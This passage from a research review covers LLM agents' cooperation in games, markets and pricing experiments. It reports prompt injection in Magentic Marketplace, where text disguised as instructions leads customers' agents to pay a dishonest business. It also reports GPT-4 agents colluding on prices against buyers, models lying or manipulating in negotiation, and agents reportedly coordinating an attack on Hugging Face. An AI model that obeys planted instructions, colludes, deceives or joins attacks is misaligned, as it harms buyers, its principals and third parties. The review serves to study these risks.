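Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. Contracts recovered four fifths of the possible gain on average, though repetition did better in the trust game. Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game, where each agent deals with two partners at once.

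Stronger models made better use of mediators. Claude and both versions of Gemini earned more than 85% of the full gain under mediation, while GPT-4o earned 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate. The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The average then rose to at least 99% under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 2% without a mechanism. The averages rose because models that used the mechanisms poorly became rarer, not because any model learned.

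Some players can lose points under contracts even when the average is high, because contracts also move points between players. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full gain, while Claude earned only 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. The paper describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

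Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. When agents saw only their partner's record in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. A selfish agent should care more about its reputation when it expects more rounds, so these agents do not seem to have responded well to the incentives.

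In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that agents find contracts and mediators easier to understand than a partner's history. He also stresses that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism, and other versions might rank differently. For example, agents might use reputation better if they could leave bad partners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut ties with defectors.

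### Testing understanding and testing willingness

Behaviour can reveal an agent's motives only if different motives would lead to different choices. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) recommends designing evaluations around this principle, to distinguish agents that cooperate for their own benefit from agents that value the other's payoff. Under the contract above, as in the supply deal, selfish and caring agents make the same choice, so the contract tests only their understanding. Some of GPT-4o's failures fit this reading, because it recognised that delegating was its best option but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

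Drafting a contract is a harder test of skill. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% did. In the trust game, Claude drafted a successful contract 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

The one-shot game without a mechanism can test willingness to cooperate, because with these payoffs an agent should cooperate only if it gives its partner's payoff more than half the weight of its own. But the prompt told the models to maximise their own points. Their defections therefore show that they followed this instruction, and are weak evidence of how much they would care about a partner's payoff without it.

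### Signals of similarity

Evidential reasoning, which can lead a selfish agent to cooperate with a near-copy, needs no enforcement. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to their partner, then had them choose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both agents would normally defect, but if one switches to cooperating, the other will switch too with probability *b*. Switching is worth 2*b* on average and defecting is worth 1, so switching is better if *b* is above one half. In a few responses, the models instead assumed that a partner who did not match them would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to three quarters.

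Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the combined payoff, so this cooperation is weak evidence of goodwill. It looks more like the selfish evidential reasoning that DTBench examines.

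Some models cooperated even when told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Models also overestimated their similarity to one another. On a test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that agents who saw the measured score nearly always defected, with an average payoff of 1.02. When the models judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers and reasoning, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

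Some versions of the signal recovered about 72% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition, mediation and contracts all recovered more in that game, although with a somewhat different set of models. Kundu and colleagues rank these versions of the signal above mediation because they compare the 72% with mediation's average over four games. A dishonest partner could also present a false score and then defect, earning 3 points while the model that trusted it got none.

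### What a contract cannot cover

Contracts did well in CoopEval, where the agents' actions were visible and payments could depend on all of them. But Huang and colleagues argue that contracts between real agents will often be incomplete. In their theory, a mechanism must apply the same rules to any circumstances it cannot distinguish, which is a problem when the best action differs between them.

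If *W\** is the highest total payoff available in a given circumstance, and *W*(*M*) is the highest total that selfish agents can reach in equilibrium under mechanism *M*, the expected loss is

Δ(*M*) = E[*W\** − *W*(*M*)] ≥ *p*γ

Here *p* is the probability of the least likely circumstance, and γ is the smallest loss from any outcome other than the best. The theorem compares the optimum with the best equilibrium, so it doesn't count losses caused by poor coordination against the mechanism.

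Huang and colleagues' theorem depends heavily on the assumption that, under every permitted mechanism, at least some circumstances have no best outcome that is also an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the important question is how often it is true. The paper shows that it holds for several common kinds of mechanism, but it fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties who can predict their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may not need to describe every event in advance. Other economists dispute how realistic those conditions are. The preprint's abstract said that "no realistic mechanism" could eliminate the loss, while the conference version says "no common mechanism".

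An example, not from the paper, shows how the loss can arise. A seller's agent can test each batch of parts before shipping it. Half the batches are risky, but only the seller's agent knows which. Testing a risky batch costs the seller $2,000 and saves the buyer $5,000. Testing a safe batch costs the seller $1,000 and saves the buyer nothing. Testing only the risky batches would give the two firms a total gain of $1,500 per batch on average. The contract can set a payment for testing, but the payment cannot depend on whether the batch was risky.

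| Payment per test | What a selfish agent tests | Total gain per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $1,000 | Nothing | $0 |
| Between $1,000 and $2,000 | Safe batches only | −$500 |
| More than $2,000 | Every batch | $1,000 |

The best payment still leaves the firms $500 short per batch. The theorem's lower bound is also $500, since each kind of batch has a probability of one half and the cheapest mistake, testing a safe batch, wastes $1,000. Asking the agent which batches are risky would not help, because a selfish agent would call them all risky to collect the payment.

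An agent that adds *w* times the buyer's payoff to its own would test the risky batches without payment if *w* were above 0.4, and would never test the safe ones. If the buyer paid $1,000 per test, the threshold would fall to 0.25, but the payment alone would not get a selfish agent to test the right batches.

### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested this idea with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, by adding hidden effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player chose whether to cooperate and whether to make a high or low effort. The agents played without a contract, with an unenforced agreement, or with a contract enforced by a program that could check only whether each player cooperated. Some prompts told agents to maximise their own payoff, some told them to maximise the group's, and some gave neither instruction. The table gives the average score out of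 100 for reaching the best joint outcome.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise group payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The first row supports the theory. With enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time on the action that the contract could be used to monitor, but they often withheld effort that could not be monitored. Their payoffs were still 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, which is better than the low score suggests. In the original game, which had no hidden effort, enforced contracts reduced the gap between selfish and prosocial agents from about 60 points to 16, too small to distinguish from chance. Enforceable agreements can therefore replace most of the goodwill when they cover all the behavior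 that matters.

The middle row is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that agents must be intrinsically prosocial. Huang and colleagues estimated from one-shot games without contracts that four of the five models gave little or no weight to the group's payoff. But with no instruction about motives, the same four scored between 80 and 96 under enforced contracts, even though their effort could not be checked. The models also did well under agreements that nobody enforced. They may tend to keep promises, or they may have treated the agreement as an instruction. Either way, a weight estimated from a game without promises does not capture a tendency that matters once agents can make promises.

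The prosocial instruction may also have helped by giving every agent the same simple goal. The instruction replaced each agent's own payoff with the group's, so the experiment does not show how much goodwill would have been enough.

In a second experiment, where agents repeatedly fished from a shared pond, some contracts failed because agents wrote them badly. When the fish regrew at a known rate, a contract could have set the best catch limits, but agents often set them too low. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was provably inefficient. Enforced contracts reduced the total catch compared with no contract, while the prosocial instruction raised it. Because a complete contract was possible here, this difference reflects the agents' drafting more than the limits of contracts.

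### Protecting prosocial agents

CoopEval's contracts are compatible with the theory of incomplete contracts. Selfish agents can often cooperate without goodwill if someone can check their actions, collect payments and write suitable terms. Repeated dealings may extend this to hidden effort that is discovered later. For instance, if the buyer eventually learns which untested batches were risky, it can switch suppliers. If nobody else ever learns what the agent knew, payments cannot depend on that knowledge, so the result depends on how much the agent cares about others or whether it keeps its promises.

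Relying on goodwill also creates a risk of exploitation. The 2-point contract raises a cooperator's payoff against a defector from 0 to 2 and leaves the defector with 1, so enforcement protects a caring agent as well as motivating a selfish one. Enforcement cannot give the same protection when actions are hidden. Suppose the buyer pays a flat fee of $1,500 per batch. If the seller's agent cares enough to test the risky batches, the seller gains $500 per batch on average and the buyer gains $1,000. But a selfish agent could take the fee and test nothing, leaving the buyer $1,500 worse off.

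Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They prove that giving weight to others' welfare never destabilises an efficient equilibrium, provided all the agents care to a similar degree. They warn that a single defector can cause collapse and gain more than the others. As a safeguard, they suggest that agents could check each other's source code for a prosocial setting before working together. A prosocial system prompt would be weak evidence of how a language model will behave, because the model may not follow it. The similarity experiments also suggest that some agents would trust a prosocial label without checking what it was based on.

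## Agents in markets and cooperation that harms outsiders

The agents in the contract experiments played for points, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without asking anyone for approval.

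Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees exchanged goods according to only one of the all-Opus versions, and learned which one only after completing a survey.

In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants' ratings of individual deals were around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. One participant ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. An agent that does not know enough about what its principal wants can therefore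 close a deal that both sides accept but that benefits the principal little.

### What a stronger model was worth

The comparison between Opus and Haiku comes mainly from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. Participants with Opus made about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For 44 items, an Opus agent was the seller in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Using all four markets, Anthropic estimates that for the same item Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of only $12.

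The price differences show skill at claiming value. The additional deals could reflect skill at creating value, but Opus and Haiku agents were competing for the same items, so some of these deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of about 196 each, so the all-Opus market that counted was not unusually busy.

Participants with the weaker model hardly seemed to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for participants with Opus. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They could see both sets of results, and 17 preferred their Opus results while 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but a sample this small could also miss a moderate preference for Opus.

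Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether its items sold. It also had no significant effect on the prices the agent got, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. Using a stronger model would have improved an employee's prices more than telling the agent to bargain aggressively.

### A simulated market with hundreds of agents

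Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation built mostly at Microsoft, tested agents in a larger market with invented customers and businesses. In the main version, 100 customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The customer's payoff from a purchase was

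*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *V* is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. A customer whose meal costs $12 on average would therefore gain $12 by buying it at that price from a restaurant with the requested outdoor seating, and lose $12 by buying it from one without.

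Bansal and colleagues define consumer welfare as the sum of customers' payoffs, so it leaves out the businesses and rises even when the only change is that a customer pays less. The joint gain in this task comes from finding a business that meets the customer's request.

When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible consumer welfare. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered welfare further. With 100 results instead of three, consumer welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not do better.

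The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell. However, their separate test of search order used three identical businesses, and if the offers in the first-offer test were also identical, customers lost nothing when agents accepted the first one. A test with a better second offer would show how much customers lose when agents accept the first.

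Some businesses in the simulation advertised dishonestly, using invented awards, made-up reviews or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to mislead, and the false instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. All of these models now have successors, so these weaknesses may have changed.

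### When sellers cooperate against buyers

Price collusion is the standard example in economics of a deal that harms outsiders. The sellers all earn more by keeping their prices above the competitive level, and their customers pay more.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in charge of prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 periods, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They could not communicate. With prices scaled so that each unit costs 1 to make, firm *i* sells

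*qᵢ* = 100*xᵢ* / (1 + *x₁* + *x₂*), where *xᵢ* = exp(8 − 4*pᵢ*)

A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival, while others stop buying altogether. The agents did not know the formula relating price to these losses.

The table applies the formula to sellers with three different motives, each setting a price once. The first two prices are the benchmarks that Fish and colleagues use. The third row is an additional calculation, as is the buyers' surplus, which measures how much better off buyers are than if they bought nothing.

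| What each seller maximises | Price | Profit per seller | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 1.47 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Both sellers' profits | 1.92 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| Everyone's gains, including buyers' | 1.00 | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |

Both sellers gain in the move from the first row to the second, earning about 23 more between them, but buyers lose about 39. Goodwill between the sellers makes buyers worse off here because a seller that cares about its rival as much as about itself has no reason to undercut it. An evaluation of prosocial disposition therefore has to specify whose interests the agent gives weight to.

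Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. In the main experiment, from late 2023 and early 2024, both agents ran on GPT-4. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were higher with the first, which also brought profits close to the maximum the pair could earn together.

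When agents with the two prompts competed, the one with the first prompt kept its price higher, and its rival earned more by undercutting it. The agent that was better at keeping prices high with a partner given the same prompt was therefore also easier to exploit.

The high prices seem unlikely to come only from agents not knowing how to set them, since GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs when it was the only seller. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with lower prices for several periods, and they sometimes wrote in their plans about avoiding a price war. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the experiment from an early period, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

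Even so, the agents did not respond to incentives as a calculating colluder would. A seller that cares less about future profit should be more willing to undercut, because the resulting price war reduces only later profit. When the researchers told agents that earlier profit was always preferable, the average price was 1.69, the same as without that instruction.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.2 per firm. By Sourbut and colleagues' formula for collective capability, the sellers secured about 43% of the extra profit available from working together. If both had charged a steady 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so their prices must have differed from each other or varied between runs or periods. GPT-5.2 colluded less profitably than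 GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but still at the buyers' expense.

In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would help form a cartel. It refused and described such collaboration as illegal and unethical, so asking the model about its attitude would not have revealed the problem.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied Germany's retail petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software predates today's language-model agents, so the results concern automated pricing more generally.

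The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each one set prices. The signs included more price changes per day and faster reactions to competitors, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks, which happened at about 20% of stations. Stations that choose new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

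Adopting the software raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. If the software had raised margins merely by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), reports that prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank, in two-station markets where both stations adopted. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the algorithms took time to learn. The draft's average estimate was 9% instead of 15%, so the effect's exact size depends on the method.

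In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Faster reactions are weak evidence by themselves, because the researchers had used reaction speed to identify adopters. The different response to cuts and rises is more informative, because it would discourage stations from undercutting each other. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same software, which might coordinate prices for all its users, or different programs that had each learned not to undercut.

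Clark and Ershov point out that competition law in most countries targets explicit communication between firms, so firms that adopt such software independently would not break it. They suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high.

### Skills that also help with deception and threats

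Collusion can harm outsiders even when the colluding parties treat each other well. Agents can also use their cooperative skills to harm a partner. This dual-use argument applies to each means of cooperation that Dafoe and colleagues describe. An agent that understands what its partner believes can explain a beneficial deal more clearly or tell a more convincing lie, and good communication helps with both. An institution that monitors promises can also monitor whether cartel members keep their prices up.

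In the first section's supply deal, an agent could use a binding commitment to make either a trade or a threat. Suppose the order is worth $5,000 to each firm, apart from any favours they exchange. If the agents sign a binding contract to exchange early delivery for early payment, each firm gains $11,000 in total. But the buyer's agent might instead bind itself to cancel the order unless the seller delivers early without getting early payment in return. The seller would then gain $3,000 by giving in and nothing by refusing, while the buyer would gain $13,000 if the threat worked. If the buyer's agent could not bind itself, the threat would not be credible, because cancelling would also cost the buyer $5,000.

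Some evidence suggests that general ability also helps models cooperate in harmful ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that more capable models were substantially more likely to collaborate successfully in malicious scenarios. The paper calls this a higher "propensity for successful collaboration", which combines willingness with skill, so the more capable models may have been better at carrying out the plan but no more willing to take part.

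*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that a group of agents can have goals or capabilities that none of its members has alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack served no legitimate principal.

### Testing the case for differential development

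One reply to the dual-use argument is differential development, which means prioritizing skills that help cooperation more than they help coercion or deception. This works only if such skills exist and developers can improve them without improving the harmful ones as much.

Credible disclosure, the ability to prove a private fact to someone else, is a promising candidate. A dishonest seller gains nothing from a method that proves only true claims. In the previous section's parts-testing example, the best contract left the two firms $500 short per batch because a selfish agent would call every batch risky. If the seller's agent could prove which batches were risky, the contract could pay only for testing those, and the firms would recover the $500. Proof would also protect the customers' agents that were misled by invented awards in Magentic Marketplace, provided they asked for it.

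But true claims can support a threat. The buyer's agent in the supply deal could prove that it had bound itself to cancel the order, so the seller would have no reason to hope it was bluffing. An agent that can prove its private facts may also come under pressure to reveal them, because a partner may assume that a silent agent is hiding something.

Disclosure can also help sellers collude. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Clark and Ershov note that the same data let pricing algorithms learn from competitors and monitor them perfectly. The study does not show that the reporting rule raised margins, because the rule applied both before and after stations adopted the software. Still, the rule gives sellers the data they need to detect undercutting quickly. Proof of a product's quality that only a buyer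 sees would be much less useful to a cartel.

Disclosure seems to favour cooperation over deception, but its effect on threats and collusion depends on what an agent discloses and to whom. This conclusion rests mostly on reasoning, because little evidence shows whether developers can improve the helpful skills separately from the harmful ones.

Existing models show that an agent can have some of these abilities and tendencies without others. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4o's results held up best as the lists of options grew, but it was among the easiest models to mislead. Gemini 3 Pro negotiated efficient deals while often lying. In DiffCoop-Civic, Claude Haiku could draft fair compromises but became manipulative under subtle pressure from a user. However, these differences between models do not show that training can improve one skill without changing another. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent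 Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* comes closer to showing this because its training got agents to disclose more private facts, but those agents were working together.

Researchers could test this directly by training agents to disclose information credibly and comparing them with untrained copies in three settings: a negotiation with private information, a negotiation in which threats can be profitable, and the pricing market of Fish and colleagues. The training would have favoured cooperation if, compared with the untrained copies, the trained agents achieved larger mutual gains in the first setting without extracting more through threats in the second or raising prices for buyers in the third.
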